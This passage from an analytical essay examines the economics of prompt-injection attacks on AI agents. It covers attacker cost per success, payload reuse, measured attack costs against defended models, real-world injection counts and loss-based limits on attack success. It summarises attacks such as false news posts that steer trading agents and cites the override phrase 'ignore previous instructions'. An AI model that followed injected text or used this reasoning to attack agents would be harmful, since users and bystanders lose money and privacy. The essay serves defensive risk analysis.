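Littlewood and colleagues also asked whether many small attacks are equivalent to one large attack. If attackers succeed at random and learn nothing, only their total effort matters, so 1,000 people making ten attempts each are as dangerous as one person making 10,000. They doubted that the two are equivalent, and the Shade attacker's results support that doubt, because it gained a lot from longer training while the number of attempts per scenario stayed the same. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of effort unless testers also report how much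 preparation came before them.

Attackers can also gain from failed attempts. Someone who has ruled out half of all possible passwords has fewer left to try, and could sell the list to another attacker. After one breach, the next may take almost no effort because the attacker can reuse the same weakness. A hundred successes can therefore take far less than a hundred times the effort of the first.

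Several of the researchers then tried to collect the missing data. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reported on a pilot experiment, and *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues) used a pilot to judge whether such data collection was feasible. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) used two experiments to examine the problems of measuring effort and reward. All of this work was about how to measure security, which comes before the question of how much is enough.

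Another approach calculates the attacker's effort from a map of the system. Each point is a set of privileges, and each link is a weakness that lets an attacker move from one set to another. The result depends on knowing the weaknesses, which are hard to identify in an agent that may obey an unexpected sentence.

Automated red-teaming makes an attacker's effort easier to measure, since a program can log every attempt and the computing time it used. Comparing that effort with a skilled person's is harder, because the person might find in an hour an attack that the program would never try.

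### What developers can still borrow

Limits on attack success rates can scale with the severity of the harm, as limits on accident rates do. An agent that can only draft replies can have a higher limit than one that can send money. Severity has to be based on the worst action an attacker could cause, because attackers choose their goals. Averaging across test scenarios would understate it.

The FAA also requires designers to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. The equivalent for an agent is to assume that an injection has taken control of the model and then check what the agent could do. If it could empty a bank account with no other barrier to stop it, the design fails, even if no attack succeeded in testing.

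Common-cause analysis is a search for single events that could defeat several protections at once. A developer could check whether the agent and its filter were trained on the same set of attacks, rely on the same underlying model, or could both be weakened by one software update or setting. One safeguard can also weaken another, as Anthropic's cyber filter did. A developer should not multiply the failure rates of two layers before testing them together.

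Staged exposure means releasing a product to a few users first and expanding as evidence accumulates. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, with no other evidence, a 90% chance of getting through the next stage without a failure requires that stage to be no more than a ninth as long as the failure-free record so far. Developers should measure the stage and the record in attacks received, not in days or users. A small trial may stay free of failures because it offers attackers too little to gain, and a wider release can attract more capable attackers, so the formula may overestimate the chance of success even after a long record.

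A developer can also use an error budget for attacks if it decides in advance how many successful attacks of each severity it will accept and what it will do when it reaches that number. Online services can log most failed requests automatically, but a successful injection may leave no visible sign. If investigators find only a quarter of the successful attacks, three confirmed cases suggest about twelve in total. One effective injection text could also use up the whole budget in an afternoon, so the developer needs a way to restrict the agent within hours. An attacker who knew the rule might exhaust the budget on purpose to force the product offline.

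## What an attack costs and when it pays

Measuring an attacker's effort in money allows a direct comparison with the reward. An attacker who works for profit will leave an agent alone if a successful attack costs more than it brings in, even if the attack success rate is well above zero.

### Cost per success

Suppose each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. The cost per success, meaning what an attacker spends on average to obtain one successful attack, is therefore

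c / p

At one cent per attempt and a success rate of 0.1%, the cost per success is $10. If one success is worth V dollars to the attacker, attacking pays when V is greater than c/p. It stops paying when p falls below c/V, which gives a break-even success rate for each size of gain:

| Gain from one success | Break-even rate at 1 cent per attempt | Break-even rate at $1 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
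| $10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| $1,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | 0.00001% | 0.001% |

If an agent guards something worth $1,000, one-cent attempts lose money on average only when fewer than 0.001% of them succeed. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 independent test attempts without a success to support a rate that low. If each attempt cost the attacker $1, the rate would only have to be below 0.1%, and about 3,000 test attempts would be enough. Raising the cost of an attempt a hundredfold deters a profit-seeker as much as cutting the success rate a hundredfold, and it may be much easier to verify.

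The cost of an attempt includes the attacker's expected losses. A 5% chance per attempt of losing an account that cost $20 to set up adds $1 to c. This risk deters jailbreakers, who need accounts, more than people who send injections from free email addresses.

### Measured costs

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives dollar costs for attacks on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, before and after training against prompt injection. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trains the model on fixed injections while keeping it close to the original model's behaviour on the same injected text. The original model often obeys injections, so this limits the defence. SecPO instead keeps the model close to what the original would have answered without the injection. It also trains on injections that an automated search has already strengthened.

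The researchers then attacked each version with the evolutionary search from *The Attacker Moves Second*, allowing up to 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases. They ran the same attack on two commercial models.

| Target | Cases broken within 800 attempts | Mean attempts | Mean cost | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 81.3% | 26 | $0.88 | $0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | 109 | $5.92 | $2.56 |
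| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 8.8% | 227 | $34.90 | $13.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 164 | $8.64 | $1.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 70 | $2.68 | $0.91 |

The attempts and costs are averages over successful attacks only, so they leave out what the attacker spent on cases that never broke. With SecPO, 73 of the 80 cases never broke. An attacker doesn't know in advance which cases will break, and has to pay for the failures too. Herley makes the same point about gains in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, where he says an attacker has to average them across all attacks.

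The cost of failed searches can be estimated roughly from the successful ones. SecPO's successful attacks cost about 15 cents per attempt. If failed searches cost the same per attempt, each failure of 800 attempts cost about $123, and the 73 failures cost about $9,000 in total. Spreading that over the seven successes brings the full cost to about $1,300 per success. The same calculation gives $7 for the undefended model, $18 for Meta-SecAlign and $340 for GPT-5.5. By this estimate, SecPO raised the attacker's cost about 75-fold over Meta-SecAlign, the earlier defence, compared with sixfold in the published averages.

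However, a sensible attacker with many possible targets would not make 800 attempts on each. At least four of the seven successes against SecPO came within 96 attempts. An attacker who stopped after 96 attempts on each case would have spent about $1,200 in total, or $300 per success. For GPT-5.5, five of the nine successes came within 29 attempts, and stopping there would have cut the cost per success to about $24. The two models have similar attack success rates within 800 attempts, but an attacker who doesn't care which targets they compromise would pay less than a tenth as much per success against GPT-5.5. The size of this difference is very uncertain because there were only seven and nine successes.

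Attacks also cost less as models get cheaper. The attacks in the table used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write injections. Chen and colleagues also released a version built on cheaper models, which costs less than $200 for all 80 cases even if every search fails. If that version also broke seven cases, the cost per success against SecPO would be under $29. The researchers found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help write attacks, which might keep attackers from using the best models, but some cheaper Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models complied.

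### Reusing a payload

So far the attacker has paid for each success separately. An attacker who has found a working text can send it to other people, and the search is then a one-time cost. Let F be the cost of the search, N the number of victims the text reaches, and p the chance that the finished text works on each of them. Ignoring the usually small cost of delivery, the expected profit is

N × p × V − F

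Suppose a finished attack text works half the time and each success is worth $40 to the attacker, so each victim is worth $20 on average. Suppose also that searching for the text costs $6 for Meta-SecAlign and $35 for SecPO, which are roughly the published averages.

| Search cost | Profit from one target | Profit from 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | $14 | $19,994 |
| $35 | −$15 | $19,965 |

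The better defence deters an attacker who has one low-value target, but it would barely affect an attacker who has a thousand targets, because it raises the break-even number of victims, F/(pV), from one to two. Even if the search cost $1,300, the attacker would need only 65 victims to break even.

An attacker can reuse an injection only if it works on people it was not written for. Chen and colleagues optimised each injection for a single case, so their results don't show how well one would work on a thousand inboxes. If p fell to 1% on new victims, each victim would be worth 40 cents, and the attacker would need 88 of them to recover $35. A defence that made each injection work on only one victim would therefore do more against mass attacks than one that made the search a few times longer.

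Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a product's security by its cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness in it. Schechter notes in a footnote that a system costing $1,000 to break is not strong enough to protect $100 if the attacker can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, build a model around that footnote. A company that uses the same software as many others can't consider itself safe just because breaking in would cost more than the company has to lose, since the thief counts the takings from all of them. Their "serial thief" robs one victim after another until somebody discovers the method and blocks it. If each use has a probability d of exposing the method, the thief can expect 1/d uses, and the method is worth

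(expected profit from one theft) / d

If a payload earns $20 per victim and each use carries a 1% chance of exposure, it is worth $2,000. Doubling the chance of exposure halves that to $1,000, even if the defender never catches the thief or stops a first attempt. To make a $35 search unprofitable by detection alone, the provider would need a more than 57% chance of discovering and blocking the payload after each use. These figures hold only if blocking the payload ends the thefts. A filter that blocks one wording may miss another, and the attacker would then have to pay only for a new search.

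A "parallel thief" attacks everyone at once, before anybody can respond. Each additional target makes the thief more likely to lose everything, for instance because so many identical attacks are easier to detect. If all targets hold the same amount, the most profitable number to attack is about 500 when each adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, and about 50 when each adds one percentage point. Schechter and Smith warn that identical defences keep the added risk low, because a method that gets past one will probably get past the rest. Customers of the same agent provider are in that position. Schechter and Smith recommend varying defences and quickly sharing information about attacks, both of which raise the risk of each additional target.

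Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) addresses how much a defender should spend on raising these costs, and Schechter and Smith cite it for the best response of a defender acting alone. The usual economic rule is to keep spending as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. A customer who counts only its own losses would stop much sooner than a provider who counts the losses of every customer the same payload could reach. Decisions about model training and shared filters are therefore better based on the total losses across those customers.

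### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most people who neglect their security come to no harm, even though reuse can make attacks very profitable. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain this by the attacker's average return. An attacker who knows the name of somebody's dog may occasionally get into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

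Their attacker uses one method on a large population. Expected profit is

(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) − C

where pᵢ is the chance that the method works on person i, Gᵢ is the gain from that person, C is the cost of reaching everyone, and s is the chance that an outside check, such as a bank's fraud department, stops the theft anyway. A few very weak targets don't make the sum positive if the attacker can't tell who they are. Florêncio and Herley conclude that careless users are protected by the care of everyone else, which keeps the average return too low for anyone to bother.

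An attacker who has to put work into each victim will ignore nearly everyone, because good targets are rare and hard to pick out in advance. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker then has to find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among the rest. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average.

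A successful break-in also doesn't guarantee a profit. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs accomplices to move the money on before the bank notices. Herley argues that a shortage of accomplices limits this kind of theft more than a shortage of passwords does. He cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 but apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

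For an agent, V is the money the attacker ends up with from a forwarded email or a changed payment. Developers can reduce V without making the model more resistant to attack. If delaying payments lets the bank or the user stop nine thefts in ten, the attacker's expected gain falls as much as it would from a tenfold cut in the attack success rate.

Being one of many targets may protect agents less than it protects people. In Florêncio and Herley's analysis, users differ in how careful they are, so any one method of attack fails on most of them. A million customers of one agent share a model and its filters, so their average resistance could drop suddenly when an attacker finds wording that works.

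The injections that *BrowseSafe++* collected from real websites were of low quality, which is consistent with attackers not yet finding the investment worthwhile. Allodi and Massacci offer a reason this could last a while. In their model, building an exploit has a high fixed cost, so mass attackers use only one weakness per software version, prefer simple ones and are slow to adopt new ones. A large set of recorded attacks fitted these predictions. A quiet first year is therefore weak evidence that an agent is secure, since attackers may still be earning enough from older methods.

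### Small targets become worth attacking

Language models may weaken the protection that ordinary people get from being unprofitable to attack. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula as above: profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and building the attack. Attackers used to choose between a careful attack on one rich target and a crude attack on millions. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers mostly left small programs alone.

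Carlini and colleagues argue that language models change both parts of the formula. They lower the fixed cost by finding simple flaws in obscure software, and they raise the profit per victim by working out what each one would pay to protect. The researchers tested the second idea on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found about 300 passwords, but nearly a third of its hits were false. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its hits were real. It cost $60 to $100, less than a dollar per employee. The researchers calculated that an attacker would do better with the model if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

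The model could also find secrets that no pattern-matching tool would recognise, such as an executive's affair with a colleague. A blackmailer would need this kind of secret, and finding one used to take a person many hours of reading a stranger's correspondence. An attacker who has taken over somebody's email agent might not have to pay for the reading, because the agent could do it on the victim's subscription.

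Carlini and colleagues said that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely in 2025, but they expected prices to fall. Prices had already fallen a hundredfold between the original GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, which was also more precise at this task. Finding flaws has also become cheaper. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, describes a search that found a bug reviewers had missed for 27 years, in 1,000 attempts at about $20 each. If that bug were the only result, the success cost about $20,000, which is too much to spend on attacking a program with a few hundred users but very little for one with millions.

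### One post that reaches every agent

Automated share trading is an extreme case of reuse. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested an agent that reads news and market data and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. Their attacker can only post text in public places that the agent reads. The posts report false events, such as the arrest of a chief executive, and contain no hidden instructions. The agent acts on them because it is designed to trade on news.

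False reports changed the agent's decision in 62% of runs on average, compared with 14% for attempts to override its instructions. Two reports of about 30 words each worked every time on all 15 stocks tested. A language model can write such a report for less than a cent. Each success led the agent to trade about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power, and the attacker can reach other agents that follow the same feed at no extra cost.

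The $16,000 was measured on one simple agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The total for a whole population of agents is an extrapolation that assumes they all react alike. That assumption has some support, since the strongest posts changed the decisions of four models from three companies in 46% to 72% of trials. But a post about one company changed trades in another company's shares only 7% of the time, so the attacker needs a new post for each stock.

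To profit from a forced trade, the attacker has to trade ahead of the agents or take the other side, which requires capital and a brokerage account. Wang and Saxena estimate the gain at very roughly $10 per agent. At that rate, an attacker who spent $5,000 setting up the trades and covering the legal risk would need more than 500 agents to react. In one arrangement, three analyst agents reported to an aggregator before the trading agent decided, and the success rate fell from 75% to 9%. The attacker would then have to reach about eight times as many agents, which may be no obstacle if thousands of them read the same feed.

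The attacker's gain is also a poor measure of the victim's loss. When the researchers spread false good news for two months, the victims ended up an average of $1,309 better off than without it because the market happened to be rising, but they had also taken on risks they never chose. With false bad news, they lost an average of $309.

### Putting a price on attempts

Schechter suggested using rewards to measure the cost to break a product. If a company pays $500 for the first working attack on a rival's product, then breaking that product costs at most $500, since a criminal could have bought the same attack at that price. To find a lower bound for its own product, the company offers a reward for every new weakness and repairs each one until the reports stop. It can avoid overpaying by starting low and raising the reward gradually, because a tester who holds out for more risks losing the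 reward to somebody else.

Upper bounds on the cost of attacking an agent are easy to obtain. In Gray Swan's competition, $40,000 in prizes produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 per success. Lower bounds are harder to obtain because reports of successful attacks would have to stop, and in that competition they showed no sign of stopping. A developer could count techniques instead of attack texts, but would then have to decide when two attacks use the same technique.

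In the 2024 Freysa game, players paid a fee for each message they sent to an AI agent that controlled a pool of money, trying to make it release the funds. The fee rose as the game went on. A player who cares only about money should pay as long as p × V, the chance of success times the prize, is greater than the fee. With a prize of $10,000 and a fee of $100, for example, a player should send a message only if they think it has more than a 1% chance of working.

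A fee that rises with each message quickly makes long searches expensive. If the first message costs $1 and each one after it costs 1% more than the last, the 500th costs $143 and all 500 cost about $14,400, compared with $500 at a flat $1 each. However, when many people play, each pays only for their own messages, so nobody faces the full total. The fee also has to apply to every attempt. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the agent, or plant text on a web page that it will read, avoids the fee. Charging for attempts therefore suits services that attackers must use directly, but it does little about hostile content that arrives from outside.

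### Attackers who do not need a profit

All these calculations assume that the attacker wants money. Carlini and colleagues list several attackers who did not, including the creator of the Morris worm, an early program that spread itself across the internet, who acted out of curiosity, and the protesters who defaced the US Justice Department's website in 1996. Florêncio and Herley exclude from their model attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as well-resourced attackers with a particular target.

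A spy usually has a budget and a particular target, and wants to know how likely the budget is to be enough. At c dollars per attempt, a budget of B dollars pays for B/c attempts. By the retry formula, a budget equal to the cost per success gives about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and three times that budget gives 95%. The average chance is lower when targets differ in difficulty. In the SecPO test, a spy who needed one particular case and was willing to pay about $123 for all 800 attempts would have had roughly a 9% chance. Spending more might not have helped, because the remaining cases could be far harder. A thief who can choose among victims cares about the cost per success across all of them, whereas a spy cares about the share of targets that withstand a given budget. SecPO looks strong by both measures. GPT-5.5 did nearly as well as SecPO by the spy's measure but looks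 much weaker by the thief's.

Saboteurs don't have to turn access into money, so they avoid the obstacle Herley considers most important. Schechter and Smith point out that competitors and terrorists gain from the damage itself, and that terrorists can also spread the cost of a search over many victims. In 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. According to Wang and Saxena, US shares lost an estimated $136 billion in three minutes. A saboteur who wanted the same effect on trading agents would only have to get the post published, without the capital and brokerage account that a profit-seeker needs.

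Hobbyists have small budgets, but they may work for free. Prizes in Gray Swan's competition averaged $86 per participant across 464 people, or about 15 cents per attempted attack. Some participants hoped for a larger share and others may have wanted the reputation, but few can have taken part for the expected pay. If people like them publish a working payload, a profit-seeker can use it without paying for the search, and F in the profit formula falls to almost zero.

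## From tolerable harm to a permitted rate

Saboteurs and hobbyists may keep attacking an agent after attacks stop being profitable, so a developer also needs to base the permitted rate on what victims lose.

### The defender's formula

The expected loss in a year is

E × p × D

where E is the exposure (the number of attacks that reach deployed agents that year), p is the share that succeed, and D is the average loss per success. If the developer will tolerate a loss of T dollars a year, the permitted rate is

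T / (E × D)

Suppose an email assistant's users together receive 100 hostile emails a day, or 36,500 a year. Each successful attack costs $500, and the developer tolerates $100,000 in losses a year. The permitted rate is then 100,000 / (36,500 × 500), or about 0.55%. If each successful attack costs $50,000, the permitted rate falls to about 0.0055%.

Some attackers already aim for losses that large. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud from October in which emails asked financial controllers for about $88,000 and carried invisible instructions for email agents. The average loss would be lower if most companies caught the fraud before paying, but the table includes the full amount for comparison.

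| Loss per success | Permitted rate | Successes per year | Test attempts needed, no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.55% | 200 | 550 |
| $50,000 | 0.0055% | 2 | 55,000 |
| $88,000 | 0.0031% | 1.1 | 96,000 |

Errors in the inputs produce proportional errors in the limit. If exposure and loss per success could each be ten times higher or lower than the developer's estimate, the correct limit could be anywhere from 0.0055% to 55% when the calculated limit is 0.55%. The method Google describes for estimating the "risk" from prompt injection measures only the success rate, p, which helps to track whether defences are improving but not to decide whether they are good enough.

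Exposure and success rate must also refer to the same set of attacks. Microsoft is previewing a filter that isolates emails containing malicious AI instructions before delivery. Suppose such a filter stops 90% of 36,500 hostile emails, and the agent follows the instructions in 2% of those that get through. Then 73 attacks will succeed, which is 2% of the 3,650 delivered emails or 0.2% of all 36,500. Multiplying the delivered emails by 0.2% would count the filter twice and predict only about seven successes.

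Averages can mislead when attackers differ in skill. Suppose 36,000 of the attacks are crude and succeed 0.01% of the time, while 500 are skilled and succeed 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.15%, well under the 0.55% limit. But if each successful crude attack causes a $500 loss and each successful skilled attack a $5,000 loss, the expected loss is about $252,000, nearly all of it from the skilled attacks. Multiplying the total number of attacks by the overall success rate and the loss per success, averaged over all attempted attacks, would give only about $30,000. A developer should therefore calculate the expected loss for each kind of attack and add the results.

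### How many attacks reach agents

The broadest public count of prompt injections comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), which searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After removing tutorials and other harmless matches, it found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

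Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. Few of them were attempts to steal from a user. More than half were instructions to produce junk, such as random numbers. Thousands more came from site owners who wanted to stop AI companies from reusing their text or to detect automated visitors. Only 13 were attempts to extract data, and nine of those were requests for the agent's own instructions.

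At these rates, agents that read a million random pages a day would encounter about 2,900 pages with injections each year, at most about three of them with injections meant to extract data. Real agents don't read pages at random, and injections were rarer on the most popular sites and more common on some job and shopping sites. The researchers call their count a lower bound because it omits most pages behind logins, text inside images, injections with unfamiliar wording, and sites that show the injection only to AI agents. It also counts each page once, however many agents read it.

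*AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026) searched the same public archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute number and described most of the attempts as unsophisticated. A three-month trend is weak support for a forecast, but if that growth continued for a year, the number of injections would triple. A developer whose exposure grew at the same pace would then have to cut its permitted rate by two thirds to keep expected harm the same.

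Exposure can be far higher where the person writing the text has something to gain. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 resumes from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence automated screening, roughly 1,200 times the share of web pages with injections. But more than 90% of the hidden passages contained only data, such as lists of skills. If only hidden instructions count as attacks, the share falls below about 0.1%, so the definition of an attack alone could change the permitted rate more than tenfold.

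Counts from email are much rougher. Anna Bertiger and Luke Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, say they rarely see the kind of injection that makes headlines. They put it at less than 1%, but don't say of what. Wescott told IT Brew he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases of a different kind in one week. These emails contained hidden newsletter text or fiction, meant to make an AI spam filter classify them as harmless. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (2026), their colleagues Scholten and Filar report that almost all the injections they see are attempts to fool security tools. Such attacks can help a fraudulent email reach an inbox, but they don't make an assistant act for the attacker.

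Microsoft searched email for web links designed to plant a recommendation in an AI assistant's memory, typically by asking it to remember a company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, it found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses. This count doesn't measure how many people received the prompts, and a prompt has no effect unless the user clicks the link. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both recipients and their AI assistants, but *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

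A developer needs to know how many harmful attacks will reach its own agents in a year, and none of these counts measures that. The number could be very large. Microsoft (2026) detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026. At that volume, one injection per 10,000 emails would amount to about 3 million a year, though filters would stop many before an agent read them. People can also write attacks quickly when they have a reason to. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that participants in one public contest made 461,640 submissions against an email assistant, including repeats and some that only probed the defences.

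### When attackers respond to the rate

The formula treats exposure as fixed, but exposure depends partly on how well attacks work. Google says attackers weigh costs against benefits, and it expects more attacks as agents become more valuable targets and automation lowers costs. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to use against AI agents. Bertiger and Wescott expect attacks on agents that manage mailboxes to stay rare until such agents are common. Exposure measured before a product is widely used may therefore be far lower than its exposure in later years.

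A lower success rate can also lead to more attacks. If an attacker needs two successes a month and a new filter halves the success rate, the attacker can send twice as many emails. The developer would then meet a stricter limit, but the victims would lose as much as before.

Another possible test requires attacks to be unprofitable, which means keeping the success rate below the attacker's break-even point. The table compares this test with the expected-loss test for two invented products. Each product receives 36,500 attacks a year, each attack costs the attacker one cent, and each developer tolerates $100,000 in losses.

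| | Small payments | Business records |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's loss per success | $500 | $50,000 |
| Attacker's gain per success | $100 | $20 |
| Limit from expected loss | 0.55% | 0.0055% |
| Limit from attacker's profit | 0.01% | 0.05% |

For the payment agent, the profit test is 55 times stricter. At a success rate of 0.1%, victims would lose about $18,000 a year, well within the tolerated amount. But each attempt would cost the attacker one cent and earn ten cents on average, so attackers would have reason to send more. At 200,000 attacks a year, victims would lose $100,000.

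For the agent with access to business records, the expected-loss test is nine times stricter. An attacker who deletes records and demands a ransom rarely gets paid, so the attack earns little even though it does great damage. At a success rate of 0.02%, the attacker would lose money on average, but 36,500 attacks would still cost the victims $365,000. Attacks like this can also come from people who don't expect a profit. Google found websites with hidden instructions to delete all the files on a visitor's computer, and concluded that most of the injections it saw were experiments or pranks.

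A developer can protect against both problems by using the lower of the two limits. For the payment agent, that limit is 0.01%, and showing that the agent meets it takes about 30,000 independent test attempts with no successes. A developer who can't show this should recalculate the expected-loss limit with a much higher exposure, on the assumption that attacks will multiply. At ten times the exposure, for example, the payment agent's limit would be 0.055%.

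### Losses that arrive together

Two deployments can have the same expected annual loss but very different losses in their worst years. Suppose attacks on the payment agent succeed an average of 200 times a year, and each success loses $500. If the successes are independent, the total loss will stay below about $117,000 in 99 years out of 100, and the developer can budget for it.

Now suppose that there are no losses in most years, but about once in 50 years an attacker finds a text that works on all 10,000 users at once. That event would cost $5 million, so the expected loss is still $100,000 a year. A budget of $117,000 would be enough in 49 years out of 50 but far too small in the other. The developer would also have little warning, because the chance of no loss in the first ten years is 82%.

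Losses are likely to be correlated across agents because agents share models, filters and weaknesses. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all through the same flaw. Their targets ranged from Anthropic's Chrome extension to the memory an agent keeps between sessions. Attackers also reuse their texts. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected. Blocking a few templates could therefore stop most of today's attacks, but if a popular template that is now harmless started working, it would already be in many places.

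Email can spread an attack faster than a provider can respond. On June 1, 2026, Microsoft observed an automated fraud campaign reach more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in less than three hours. The emails were ordinary requests for customer data and salary payments, with no reported instructions for AI agents. If each had reached an agent and carried an injection that worked 1% of the time, about 670 would have succeeded. At $500 each, they would have cost $335,000, which is more than three years of tolerated losses. If the injection had worked every time, the cost would have been $33.5 million.

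A developer can set a separate limit on the loss from any single event. If it can absorb at most $2 million and each success costs $500, one text must not succeed against more than 4,000 users before the provider blocks it. Meeting this limit depends on how quickly the provider notices an attack and how many agents can read the text in the meantime, and further tests of the success rate don't measure either.

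Even one successful attack can be a disaster if the agent has enough power. Suppose a company's payment agent could transfer $10 million, and the company would accept such a loss only once in 1,000 years. If the agent faced 36,500 attacks a year, the company could tolerate at most one success in 36.5 million attacks. The expected loss would be only $10,000 a year, but supporting that rate would take about 110 million independent test attempts with no successes. The company would do better to lower the amount that the agent can transfer without approval.

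### Who bears the loss

The formula doesn't specify whose losses count, and a developer that counts only its own can set the limit much too high. Suppose each successful attack costs $500, of which the developer refunds $50 and the user loses the rest. If the developer counted only refunds, it could stay within $100,000 a year at a success rate of 5.5%. That rate would allow 2,000 successful attacks a year, and users would lose $900,000 after refunds.

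The total also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. In the original email example, the two permitted rates each give an expected loss of $10 per user per year. At $500 per success, a user has about a 2% chance each year of a loss that most people could recover from. At $50,000, the chance is 0.02%, but the loss could bankrupt a family or a small business. A developer that spreads its losses over thousands of users may see no difference between these cases, but the users would. A limit on each user's chance of a severe loss would distinguish the two cases.

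Some of the people who bear the losses never chose to use the agent. If an injection makes an assistant forward a month of correspondence, both the user and the people who wrote those emails lose privacy. A hidden list of skills that gets one applicant through automated screening may deprive a more honest applicant of an interview, and neither the employer nor the software company is likely to record that as a loss. Users may also overlook their own losses, because they may never connect a bad purchase with a recommendation that an attacker planted in the assistant's memory. An estimate of D based on refunds or complaints would leave out all of these people.

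### How much loss is tolerable?

The formula turns a tolerated loss into a rate, but someone still has to choose that loss. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, rejects tolerating even a small success rate. Responding to Google's account of how it tests its defences, he wrote that in security "a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless". An adversary will look for the few attacks that still work, and a single theft of private data can't be undone. The retry formula supports his argument when an attacker can keep trying.

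Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) discusses an attack on Anthropic's coding agent by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time. The agent downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran code that unintentionally loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison later accepted a reader's correction that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed an instruction from the attacker. The example still supports his argument that a low average success rate offers little protection against someone who has found an attack that works. He agrees with Rehberger that if attackers might target such an agent, the only safe way to run it is in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks.

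The best reply to Willison is that a 99% filter is very useful against some attackers. If a developer faces a fixed number of crude attacks, each of which would cause a small, reversible loss, the filter cuts the total loss by 99%. Demanding zero successes would also rule out any agent whose safety depends on a model's judgement, because no amount of testing can demonstrate a rate of zero. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Adam Gavish (2026) writes that prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Willison's argument is much stronger when the agent guards something irreplaceable and the attacker can keep trying. The sandbox he recommends is itself a way to use agents despite a nonzero success rate, because it limits the damage a successful attack can do.

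Others would ask whether the developer could reasonably do more. British safety law requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court ruling, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose an agent meets its permitted rate but still has expected losses of $100,000 a year. This test would require the developer to add a $20,000 filter that halves those losses, but not a further $400,000 filter that saves another $25,000.

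The advantage of this approach is that developers can't stop improving once they reach a number that may rest on a poor estimate of exposure. It also covers easy measures that a fixed limit might not require. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 injections from their collection on 13 models asked to summarise web pages. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received a snapshot that preserved its structure. The researchers think the structure helped the models recognise hidden text. With snapshots, however, the share of runs that ended in an error rose from 0.7% to 3.5%. A developer following the British standard would have to switch to snapshots unless the burden of the extra errors far outweighed the benefit of fewer successful attacks.

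The main objection to requiring only reasonable precautions is that the risk can remain too high after a developer has taken them all. British regulators therefore treat some risks as unacceptable regardless of the cost of reducing them. A permitted rate could set a similar limit for agents, and developers would also have to go below it where doing so costs little. They would still have to estimate how long each safeguard will keep working, because a filter that halves losses this month may stop almost nothing once attackers have adapted to it.

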